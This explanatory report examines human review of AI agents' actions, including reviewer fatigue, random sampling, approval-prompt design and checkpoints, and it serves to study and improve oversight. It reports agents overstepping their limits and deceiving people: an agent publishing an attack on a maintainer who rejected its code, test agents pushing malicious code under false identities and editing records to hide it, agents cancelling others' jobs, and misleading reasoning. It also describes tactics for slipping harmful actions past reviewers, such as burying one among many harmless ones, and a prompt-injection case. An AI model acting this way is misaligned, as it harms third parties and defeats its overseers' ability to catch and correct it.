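AI can also save time on each task while making the whole workflow slower. *Queue & AI* (2026) models how this happens when errors escape review and return as rework. AI assistance relieves an overloaded team only if reviewing its output and redoing the failures together take less time than doing the work by hand.

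Falling behind may also make reviewers less careful. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes for a set number of reviews and then gets steadily worse. With that number set at 25, 57 percent of the dangerous actions got through when the software sent all 125 test actions for review, and 42 percent got through when it sent only 64 percent of them. An attacker could exploit this weakness by hiding one malicious action behind many harmless ones. In the simulation, when the software sent most routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions were enough to get the malicious one approved 40 percent of the time.

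These results follow from the assumed fatigue curve, as Turan acknowledges, and don't measure real people. But they show that asking for more approvals can reduce safety if fatigue is strong enough. Assuming that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes is generous, because Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session.

Few measurements of reviewer capacity exist. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites one comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 percent reliability, the first system needed people to review 39.2 percent of its work, and the second needed them to review 29.6 percent. If both systems handled the same volume and each review took the same time, the first would need about a third more reviewers, a difference an operator could not have predicted from the accuracy scores.

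An operator may not notice that its reviewers are overloaded. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this condition "oversight saturation" and warns that it can exist long before a visible failure. Counting the problems that reviewers find can mislead the operator, because agents look safer when reviewers miss more. In the example with full review, attentive reviewers would report 1.6 harmful actions an hour and inattentive ones 0.27.

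### What a random sample can find

Reviewers can save time by checking a random sample of actions. If a share p of all actions are violations, a sample of n actions contains at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When one action in 10,000 is a violation, a reviewer has to read about 30,000 actions for a 95 percent chance of seeing one, which takes 250 hours at 30 seconds each. A reviewer who recognises only 13.6 percent of the violations they see would have to read about 220,000 actions for the same chance of catching one.

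Sampling works much better for common problems. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (2026), a model checked about 1,600 records of agents doing research and found attempts to cheat in 39, or 2.4 percent. At that rate, a random sample of about 120 records would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one such attempt. The true rate could be higher because the model may have missed some. Each record also takes far longer to read than a single command.

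Sampling each agent separately also helps. Suppose one of the company's 1,000 agents has a faulty instruction that spoils one in 20 of its actions. A reviewer who checked about 59 of that agent's actions, roughly three hours of its work, would probably find the fault. Across the whole company, the fault affects one action in 20,000, so a reviewer sampling from all the agents together would need to check about 60,000 actions to have the same chance of finding it.

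Reviewing a sample of an agent's actions can reveal a repeated mistake, and the operator can then fix the instruction behind it. But operators can't rely on sampling to prevent any particular act. If people check a random 1 percent of actions before they happen, they can stop at most about 1 percent of the harmful ones, and checking afterwards is too late to stop even those.

### What the averages leave out

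Many actions in the example need no individual review because someone can undo them. In Anthropic's February study of agent use, only 0.8 percent of actions appeared irreversible, according to a summary by the software company Cosmic. If that share held here, people would need to review 160 actions an hour. That would take one or two reviewers if each action took 30 seconds to review, or 27 if each took ten minutes. This is the best argument that human review can work at scale, provided reviewers concentrate on the irreversible actions.

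The 0.8 percent figure probably understates the reviewers' load in this example, because the 20 actions an hour are already the consequential ones. Whether an action is reversible also depends on whom it affects. An operator can delete a public post, but people will already have read it.

People may not agree on which actions are dangerous, either. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The pragmatic one labelled 87 of the 125 test actions safe and the cautious one only 45. Human reviewers might agree more, but no one can calculate a single detection rate without first deciding which actions count as dangerous.

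Errors also cluster. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes how an agent can save a mistaken result and reuse it, and how one error can cause several more. An average of two harmful actions an hour could mean none for a week and then more than 300 in an afternoon, after a bad update reaches every agent. People are more likely to notice such a burst, but they can't stop it by reviewing one action at a time. Clustering also makes the sampling calculation less reliable, because it assumes that violations are independent.

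### The queue at the other end

The company in the example can decide how many agents to run, but the people who receive the agents' work can't. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) models this problem for institutions that accept work from anyone, such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals. The number of submissions multiplied by the time each takes to review must not exceed the reviewers' available time.

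If the review load grows by 30 percent a year and capacity otherwise stays fixed, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by only 2.6 years. Permanently cutting the load by 95 percent postpones it by 11.4 years. Slowing the growth does more in the long run, since halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left. Naito calls the model an uncalibrated hypothesis, and overload occurs in it only if the load grows faster than capacity. Hiring will probably not keep pace with submissions that take little effort to produce. Automatic reviewers might, though Naito objects that someone still has to verify them.

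Some evidence of what happens when reviewers have less time comes from patent offices. Naito cites research on examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours per application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average.

Open-source maintainers face a similar problem. If one in 20 of the company's actions were a pull request to an outside project, maintainers who don't work for the company would receive 1,000 an hour. At ten minutes each, reading them would occupy 167 people full-time.

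## What happened when agents acted on public platforms

### A rejected pull request

In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, who had rejected its code. Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used open-source Python library for drawing charts, and he described the case in a series of blog posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a framework for agents that wake on a schedule and can work through accounts of their own. The agent researched him, wrote about 1,100 words attacking him and linked to them in the discussion of its rejected pull request. Shambaugh took this as an attempt to shame him into accepting the change. The agent later published an apology but left the attack online.

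Shambaugh reconstructed the timing from the agent's public activity on GitHub, the code host. The agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. It published the attack eight hours into this period, which also included the pull request and the apology.

The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack and called the project a social experiment. They had told the agent to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and open pull requests, and to keep a blog so they could read about its work instead of getting messages. Most of the operator's messages were five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". So the agent was bringing some decisions to a person, who handed them back. The operator said they hadn't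 reviewed the attack before it appeared. When the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator replied only, "you should act more professional".

The operator had taken some precautions, but mainly for their own benefit. The agent ran on a separate virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept the operator's personal data from leaking. The operator also switched between models from several providers, so any one provider looking for misuse would have seen only part of what the agent was doing.

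The agent's personality came from a text file with lines such as "Don't stand down" and an instruction to support free speech. Shambaugh was struck mostly by how ordinary the file was. It contained none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safeguards and no instruction to harm anyone. A careful operator who read it might have expected a combative agent, but probably not one that would research and defame a particular person.

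It is still uncertain how much the agent did on its own. Shambaugh estimated a 75 percent chance that it wrote the attack without its operator directing or approving it, a 20 percent chance that the operator did direct or approve it, and a 5 percent chance that a human was posing as an agent. The steady activity is good evidence that software was doing the work, and the speed and style of the posts also suggest a machine author, but neither rules out that someone sent the agent instructions along the way.

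The operator's statement doesn't establish whether the agent acted autonomously, because nobody can verify it. Read literally, one sentence means that the operator did tell the agent how to respond, though a "not" seems to be missing. The agent could also edit its own personality file, and the operator didn't know when some of the combative lines had appeared. Anthropic later described the agent as autonomous without qualification, which is more definite than this evidence allows.

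Shambaugh argues that both explanations are bad news, and the difference may not matter much to him, but it affects whether human approval could have prevented the attack. If the agent acted alone, a prompt before publication would have given the operator a chance to stop it, whereas an operator who wanted the attack would have approved it.

### False identities and a real maintainer

In July 2026, agents went further during a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. The institute was comparing two simulated networks it uses to measure hacking ability, and each agent had to solve a security challenge in one of them. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, staff ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations.

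The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of them belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, so the number of runs is a better guide to how often the behaviour occurred. It appeared in 9 of 43 runs with Mythos 5 and 1 of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms the Mythos 5 figure.

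In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used false identities to pressure one of them to accept the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public was also suspicious and opened the code only in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. The institute has found no resulting real-world harm.

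Nobody at AISI was approving each of the agents' actions, and the institute had no dedicated live monitoring of the test. Its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned behaviour began, and staff ended all the runs within an hour.

UK AISI gives several reasons not to generalise from these numbers. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, a combination that ordinary customers don't get. It hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could solve the task only by going beyond its intended scope. That mistake can't fully explain the behaviour, because agents sometimes did the same when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. The institute also found no clear sign of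 similar activity outside testing and couldn't say how likely the behaviour would be elsewhere.

Another caveat was that the agents might have taken their targets for part of the simulation. In October, the institute's researchers re-created the test in simulation and studied the model's reasoning (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*). Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, but on invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other providers gave similar results. The simulation explanation is therefore a weaker excuse than it first seemed. Anyone who oversees agents by reading their reasoning could also be misled, because the reasoning can contain a reassuring but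 false justification.

Human review arguably worked in the July incident. The maintainer looked at the code and made the right decision, despite pressure from what seemed to be several people. Unlike someone approving their own agent's commands, the maintainer was reviewing code from strangers, had no stake in getting the agent's task finished, and was not the only person who could inspect the proposal. The low detection rate among Anthropic's testers may not apply to a reviewer like this.

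The institute wrote that, in several cases, the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. Agents can also try again with little effort. If maintainers refused 95 percent of malicious proposals and the attempts were independent, 20 attempts would still give about a 64 percent chance that at least one got through. The 95 percent is only an illustration, since one refusal is weak evidence of how often maintainers would refuse.

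These readings are compatible. Human review stopped the code this time, but relying on it alone would be unwise. The reviewer worked for neither the agent's developer nor its operator, and had never agreed to take part in the test.

### Who is behind a post

AISI had records of its agents' runs, but people who meet an agent on a public platform usually see only what it posts, which may not reveal whether a person is directing it. The best-studied example is Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026. Within days, its agents had founded a religion, debated their own consciousness and published manifestos against humanity. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), a study from Tsinghua University, concluded that humans had driven most of what went viral, although many observers had taken the agents' behaviour to be spontaneous.

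There were already reasons for doubt. The security company Wiz found that the forum's claimed 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 human accounts, an average of 88 agents each. The news site 404 Media found that a security flaw let people post as any agent.

Li looked for signs of human direction in the timing of posts. An OpenClaw agent typically wakes every four hours or more, looks at the forum and decides whether to post. A person can prompt the agent at any moment, which breaks this rhythm. Li measured how regular each account was with the coefficient of variation:

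CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

An agent that posts every four hours, give or take half an hour, has a coefficient of variation (CoV) of about 0.1. One that posts after gaps of 6 minutes, 12 minutes, 42 minutes and 11 hours has a CoV of about 1.5. Li treated values below 0.5 as a sign of autonomous activity and values above 1.0 as a sign of human involvement.

The data covered 91,792 posts and 405,707 comments from 22,020 agents, of which 7,807 had posted often enough to classify. About 27 percent of those 7,807 looked autonomous, 37 percent looked human-directed, and the remaining 37 percent fell in between. Li also traced six viral themes to the first accounts that posted about them, and none of those accounts was clearly autonomous. Three had irregular timing, one was in between, and two had posted too little to classify.

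A security breach made it possible to check the method. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours after the breach and came back with every agent's login credentials reset, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. If irregular accounts had more attentive humans behind them, they should have returned first, and they did. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 88 percent were irregular, compared with 37 percent overall.

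This is good evidence that timing reflects human attention to some degree, but weaker evidence about any particular account. An agent could be classified from as few as three posts, which have only two gaps between them. Irregular timing can also come from technical faults or from an agent engaging more with some discussions than others. Li checked the timing measure against other signs of human involvement, such as promotional content, but the associations were weak.

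Regular timing doesn't rule out human direction, because a person can write a script. Four accounts produced 32 percent of all the comments in Li's data, nearly all of them on a single day. When more than one of these accounts commented on the same post, the typical gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li attributes all four accounts to one human operator. Their comments were both automated and directed by a human, so it isn't useful to ask whether "a bot" or "a person" wrote them. Similarly, the 59 hours of steady activity in the matplotlib case are better evidence of who was typing than of who had decided what to do.

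Li also reports that human influence fades quickly as agents reply to each other, halving after about 0.65 levels of replies. The evidence for this, which is how post length and similar features change down a thread, is less convincing. Average length fell from 108 words in the opening post to 19 words two replies down in threads that humans seemed to have started, and from 113 to 22 in threads that looked autonomous, so replies seem to get shorter whoever starts the thread.

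Researchers can reach quite different conclusions if they don't ask whether humans directed the agents. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) treats Moltbook as a society with no human users in the interaction loop, on the grounds that every participant is an agent. That matches the forum's official rules but leaves out the people who were prompting the agents. Public posts rarely show whether an operator ordered an action, approved it or never knew about it, and someone harmed by an agent doesn't have the records needed to find out.

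### Harm that no single approver sees

The flood of 131,000 comments on Moltbook also shows a limit of approving actions one at a time. A reviewer who looked at one comment might have found nothing wrong with it, because the problem was the number of comments.

Agents can make the same choices without being part of a spam campaign. In one experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents sent work to two places, A and B. A group could finish all eight jobs only if at least six requests went to A and at least two to B. When all nine agents ran on a model called Sol and had the same number in their instructions, they tended to choose alike. Seventeen of the 24 groups sent everything to A and finished six jobs, while the other seven sent almost nothing there and finished two to four. When the agents in each group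 had different numbers, nine groups finished all eight jobs.

Agents made nearly the same number of requests to A in both conditions, 160 and 158 out of 216. The conditions differed in which requests happened together, so someone approving requests one by one would have had almost no way to tell which arrangement was better. Agents built on the same model may be especially likely to make the same choice at the same time.

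Agents with different owners add another difficulty because each tries to satisfy a different person. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested this in *Worse Together*, using 77 scenarios across four simulated settings and up to five models. In each scenario, several users wanted something from a limited, shared resource. In some runs, one agent, the coordinator, served all of them. In others, each user had a separate agent, and the agents either could or could not message each other. The table shows the results for two Claude models when the separate agents could message each other.

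| What the users shared | What counted as success | Opus 5: one coordinator | Opus 5: separate agents | Sonnet 5: one coordinator | Sonnet 5: separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Time to merge code before a release | Value of merged code, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
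| A full clinic calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the computing task, researchers asked their agents to run jobs overnight on a budget too small for everyone. Many agents did nothing, particularly in large teams. With Sonnet 5, 66 percent of agents took some action in teams of four, but only 10 percent did in teams of sixteen. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models instead stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a good overall result could hide that an agent had cancelled somebody's work.

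In the fourth setting, which involved shared meals and travel bookings, one user made a specific request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The coordinator honoured these requests about twice as often as the separate agents did. Requests were usually missed because the agent placing the order or booking acted before the message reached it. In at least 94 percent of the runs that ended in an order or booking, someone had sent that agent the request, but the agent had the message in its working context only 47 to 67 percent of the time when it acted.

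A simple software check helped. Paliskara and colleagues repeated failed Opus 5 runs with checkout blocked until the agent had read its messages. The request was honoured in 73 percent of these runs, compared with 46 percent when they repeated the runs unchanged. Written house rules against checking out early and overriding other users also helped, but the teams still performed well below the coordinator.

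No humans approved anything in these experiments. If the agent about to place a group order had asked its user for approval, the user would probably have seen an order that suited them, with no sign of the unread message from someone else.

Stricter booking instructions closed the gap in the clinic, where the agents tended to offer urgent patients something other than a same-day appointment. The instructions raised the success rate of the separate Opus 5 agents from 71 to 95 percent, above the coordinator's 84. But the researchers could give every agent the same instructions, and on a public platform nobody may be able to do that. The coordinator also had the advantage of receiving everyone's requests, which groups of strangers would rarely allow. And the researchers used a language model to judge whether agents had consent to interfere with each other, without checking its judgments against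 people's.

An operator can have a similar problem with a team of only its own agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one coding agent with a team of nine, a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less.

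The agents couldn't meet both the detection goal and the cost goal, so they had to decide which to give up. The test set had 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so catching 27 cases would cost an average of $1,445 per patient even with no unnecessary treatment.

Teams gave up more safety than single agents did, but the size of the gap varied widely. With Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught by the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. An operator who had tested only a single agent, or a team on a different task, could not have predicted these results.

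Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Each coder had one part of the software to write. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished software on real data, to notice that it was missing patients and, if they noticed, to try to fix it. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average, and the gap fell to 4 points once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours. The explanation worked less well for the news task, where the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

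In several of the attempted remedies, a coder agent couldn't finish its part until a reviewer agent had approved it. This did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the system as a whole. Human reviewers might have done better, but the result is at least a warning that approving every piece of a job doesn't amount to checking the whole.

The most reliable approach was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the finished system, let it change any file, and have the project manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models. They also compared teams with single agents on ten consulting tasks. The gap between the two was clear with Opus 4.1 but smaller with most of the newer models.

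A company can appoint a safety lead for its own agents, but when agents belong to many operators, nobody has that authority over all of them, except perhaps the platform they meet on. At AISI, one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents in separate runs found and used what it had left, so a person watching only one run could have missed the connection.

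People can also coordinate agents deliberately. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warned about this in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, January 2026). They describe large numbers of AI-run personas that keep stable identities, adapt to the people they talk to and work towards a common goal, with little human supervision. Such a swarm could make a fringe opinion look like the view of many independent people. The article is a forecast and doesn't measure how well such campaigns work. Requiring the operator to approve each message would slow such a campaign but wouldn't prevent the harm, because the operator intends it.

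### Whose interests the approval protects

An operator's approval mainly protects the operator. Operators know what they want and lose out if the agent deletes their files or spends their money badly. Approval protects other people to the extent that the operator cares about them or is accountable for what happens to them. Yan's participants showed some sign of this, as they were more careful with their own travel plans than with airport staff's time.

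Some operators have reasons to care. AISI is a public body with a reputation to protect. After its incident, it told GitHub what had happened, worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind, contacted the people affected and published an account. The matplotlib operator was anonymous, kept the agent running for six days after the attack and never explained why. Legal responsibility could give such operators more reason to be careful, but only if someone can find them.

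Without a careful operator, third parties depend on whatever checks they have themselves, and these vary with the action. A pull request can't change a project until a maintainer accepts it, so the maintainer is also a human in the loop. But an author can publish a blog post without anyone else's permission, so Shambaugh could reject the agent's code but had no say over what it published about him.

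Edits to an open wiki are often checked after they appear. In May and June 2026, agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German programming wiki run by volunteers, apparently using it as a message board. They signed some pages with names that identified them as OpenAI's, and server logs also linked them to infrastructure the company sometimes uses. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring didn't flag the activity. Two outside researchers uncovered it in late August. The wiki's moderators had already spent part of June deleting pages, so any oversight the agents had at OpenAI didn't protect the volunteers.

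Human review can work and still expose the reviewer to attack or pressure. Shambaugh and the maintainer in the AISI incident both kept unwanted code out of software that other people rely on. Shambaugh then faced a public attack, and the other maintainer had already faced pressure from people who didn't exist. Maintainers who expect such treatment may become more careful, but they may also give in or stop reviewing strangers' code.

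Shambaugh was unusually well prepared for the attack. He recognised at once that an agent had written it, had already removed his personal information from data brokers, and had several hours free that day to write a reply. He doubts that the next thousand people will be as ready. He also compares the agent with Ars Technica, a technology news site whose reporter used AI to cover the story and published invented quotations attributed to him. The site retracted the article, the reporter apologised, and readers knew whom to hold responsible. To find the agent's operator, however, Shambaugh had to appeal to everyone running an OpenClaw agent to check whether it was theirs. He could ask the operator to shut it down only after the operator chose to come forward.

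## Giving people fewer and better decisions

An operator who gets hundreds of requests to run a command has little information to judge them by and little reason to read them. The same person may do better with a few questions they can answer, such as whether a project would welcome machine-written code, or whether a post is fair to the person it names. Software often lacks the information to settle these questions. Claude Code users also reject whole plans far more often than single commands, which suggests that people are more willing to object when they have an opinion. These are reasons to keep a person in the loop but change what the agent asks them.

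### What the prompt shows

An approval prompt can be accurate and still leave out what the user needs to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. The agent reads a supplier's note containing hidden malicious instructions and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the user can't tell from the request that sending the file would break their instruction.

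The researchers tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Also the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
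| Also the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The last two prompts contained identical information, and the difference between them (39 harmful approvals out of 120 compared with 29) could be due to chance. Stating the consequence made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, as participants approved 7 of 30 such requests with either prompt. As in most of the earlier experiments, harmful requests were far more common than in ordinary work.

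The fuller prompts took about twice as long to answer as the shortest one. An operator has time for that when making ten decisions a day, but hardly when making hundreds.

But asking people less often doesn't seem to be enough. In Yan's simulated day, one group saw only the ten actions that a model had picked out, including all seven that overreached. They approved 46 percent of those seven, while people who were asked about all 18 actions approved 40 percent of the same seven. There was no sign that fewer prompts made people more careful, although the study took about 11 minutes, which may be too short for fatigue to matter.

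### Choosing the checkpoints

A checkpoint is a point fixed in advance where a person must decide. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes one way to place checkpoints. The software blocks actions on a forbidden list, allows those on a low-risk list, and sends the rest to a person. What goes on each list depends on how much damage an action could do and whether anyone could undo it. On public platforms, it also matters who would be harmed and whether the agent has done similar things before.

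A rough calculation shows how these considerations fit together. A check is worth making if

q × d × L > c

where q is the probability that the action is wrong, d is the share of wrong actions the reviewer would catch, L is the loss that nobody could reverse afterwards, and c is the cost of checking. Severe and irreversible actions have a high L. For a new kind of action, q is unknown and it is safer to assume that it is high.

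Losses to third parties need separate attention because an operator may leave them out of L. Suppose that one in 100 of an agent's posts about named people is defamatory, that each defamatory post takes up 100 hours of its victim's time, and that a reviewer would catch half of such posts. Reviewing a post then saves victims 30 minutes on average, which easily justifies the five minutes the operator spends reading it, but the operator gets none of that saving.

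Checkpoints can become less frequent as evidence builds up. Zhu and Cai call this *justified delegation*, which means letting an agent do more only where there is evidence that its authority has limits and that people can detect its failures and recover from them. The evidence has to concern the kind of action being delegated, because a long record of good bug fixes is of little use in predicting how an agent will behave in an argument.

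Users may not place checkpoints well on their own. Yan had a third group of 35 people set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. When later prompted about overreaching actions, they approved two-thirds of them. Fifteen of the 31 who were asked let the agent post publicly about their travels, compared with 7 of 34 in the group asked to approve every action. Overall, the rule-setters blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than that group.

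It isn't clear why. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan also added people to this group after random assignment ended, which weakens the comparison. Still, the result gives developers a reason to offer defaults that settle the clear cases, instead of leaving users to set every rule themselves.

### Sorting one agent's actions

The agent from earlier that contributes to open-source projects might have these settings:

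| Action | Main harm if it goes wrong | Can anyone undo it? | Who bears the harm | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading public code | The agent picks up hidden instructions | Usually, if the agent works in isolation | Mostly the operator | Allow |
| Opening a change request | Wasted time, or bad code if the project accepts it | The request, but not the time spent on it | Maintainers and their users | Review in batches |
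| Replying to a maintainer | False statements, pressure or a quarrel | Only before the maintainer reads it | The maintainer | Review in batches, but always ask after a refusal or complaint |
| Publishing a post about a named person | Lasting damage to a reputation | Hardly | The person named | Always ask |

Reading code belongs under "allow" only if the agent cannot access passwords or private files. Otherwise, instructions hidden in the code could lead the agent to leak them.

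Finished change requests can wait in a private queue until the operator reviews them, perhaps once a day. A few hours' delay seldom matters for a bug fix. Reviewing the requests together also lets the operator notice when the agent is about to send a dozen of them to one volunteer, which wouldn't be obvious from a dozen separate prompts. If the agent has never contributed to a project before, the operator should first find out whether the project accepts machine-written code.

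Replies are the hardest to sort. An explanation of how a test works can be reviewed in the daily batch, but a reply to someone who has just refused the agent's code should be reviewed individually. The agent that attacked Shambaugh reported comments to its operator, who told it to respond without asking. A checkpoint would have helped only if the software had required the operator to read and approve the text.

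For a post about a named person, "Publish blog post?" would be a poor prompt. It would have looked harmless to that operator, who had asked the agent to keep a blog. A better prompt would include the full text and the fact that the person named had just rejected the agent's code. An operator might reasonably allow an agent to look up a maintainer's past work or to draft some text, but as with the invoices, the harm comes from the combination.

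### Approving plans and batches

Approving a plan replaces many small decisions with one larger decision at the start, when the user can still easily correct a misunderstanding. Magentic-UI, the system that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied, lets users edit the plan before it runs and still prompts them to approve each irreversible action.

People can also approve a plan without checking it carefully. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-written plans for five writing tasks, along with drafts based on those plans. Three of the plans contained an error, such as a missing step. Some participants had to answer questions about what the plan assumed, some about what would happen if a step changed, and some about both. A control group answered no questions of either kind.

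The questions about assumptions reduced acceptance of faulty work the most, without increasing the mental effort participants reported. Asking both sets of questions seemed to bring no extra benefit and may have been worse. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so users' preferences may be a poor guide to which questions to ask.

The experiment involved writing rather than agents acting on accounts, and the researchers made sure every draft followed its plan, including any errors in the plan. Agents don't always follow their plans. In the biology laboratory where Passi and Singh did their fieldwork, the lead researcher described how an agent can go through the right steps to label a fly's leg movements and still attach every label to the wrong video frame, because one programming language counts from zero and another from one. The code runs without errors and the graph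 looks plausible, so someone who had approved the plan would have no sign of the mistake.

Agents also revise their plans when they meet obstacles. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems keep their boundaries in place when this happens. Approval of a plan to fix a bug would then not authorize the agent to write about the maintainer who rejected the fix.

In batch review, the agent finishes a unit of work and the operator checks all of it before anything leaves their control. Checking work that is already public is auditing. The operator should look at the work itself instead of the agent's account of it. In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, but the basket contained only two.

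*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) works out how often users should check an agent to save time. In its model, a user who finds a mistake looks for the first wrong step, corrects it and has the agent redo everything after it. Checking more often takes more attention but leaves less work to redo, so the best interval depends on the agent's error rate and on how long checking and redoing take.

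Forty-eight people then supervised agents on simulated shopping, image-editing and game tasks. Participants finished 13.5 percent faster with the model's checkpoints than with a single check at the end, and 81 percent preferred them. The checkpoints cut completion time by about 29 percent when the mistake came early, but added a little time when it came late.

Zhou and colleagues measured time, not harm, and their model assumes that the agent can redo a bad step. An agent can redo a shopping basket before payment, but it can't take back a message sent to a maintainer. Designers could use a model like this to decide how many private steps to group into a batch, with a fixed checkpoint at the step that makes the work public. Zhou and colleagues leave compulsory checkpoints for high-stakes actions to future work.

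### Keeping reviewers alert

Mitchell and colleagues also list measures aimed at the reviewers themselves, but report no trials of their own. Most of these measures come from research on other kinds of work.

One option is to have people record their own view before they see the agent's. An operator might note whether a maintainer's comment needs a reply and roughly what it should say, then compare this with the agent's draft. Writing the note first is meant to keep the draft from shaping the operator's judgment, and it also leaves a record.

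Research on AI advice gives some support for having people record their own view before they see the agent's plan. Ghosh and colleagues cite an experiment in which people relied less on wrong suggestions when they had to consider why a suggestion might be wrong, although people often found the most effective designs frustrating. Participants in Ghosh and colleagues' study saw the plan before answering any questions, so it doesn't test recording a view first. Asking people to write down their view would be reasonable before an agent posts about a named person, but people won't do it for hundreds of commands.

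Planted errors, like the dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment, test whether reviewers are paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers who miss one could take a break, change tasks or be retrained. The experiment shows that planted errors can measure how well people supervise agents, but it is unknown whether they improve supervision. They might help by giving reviewers something to find more often, but reviewers might also learn to recognise the planted requests.

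A single miss is weak evidence of whether a reviewer is attentive. If an attentive reviewer catches 80 percent of planted errors and an inattentive one catches 13.6 percent, the attentive reviewer has less than a 1 percent chance of missing three in a row, while the inattentive one has about a 64 percent chance.

Keeping such records is workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. So is timing reviewers' decisions or tracking how often they disagree with the agent. An employer could use the data in performance reviews, and reviewers who know that the software times them may leave a prompt open for longer without reading it. Reporting results only for whole teams would protect individuals, but then the employer couldn't tell who needs a break.

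Breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks are familiar remedies for fatigue, but no one seems to have tested them on people who supervise agents. Anthropic's experiment suggests that breaks might help only modestly. Its testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so keeping everyone as alert as they were at the start would raise the share caught by only three or four percentage points. Rotation may help more over months if it includes doing the work without an agent, since that preserves skill. But someone who has just rotated in doesn't know what the agent has been doing.

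Separating roles means the person who approves an action gains nothing from approving it. Mitchell and colleagues take this idea from general work on human oversight, and it also seems untested for agents. The maintainer who refused malicious code during the UK AISI incident had this kind of independence, which may have helped, but that is one case. A company could give another team the final say over what its agents publish, but someone who runs an agent alone has nobody else to ask. Passi and Singh add that reviewers need time for the work and the authority to halt an agent or revoke its credentials.

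### Whether to build fully autonomous agents

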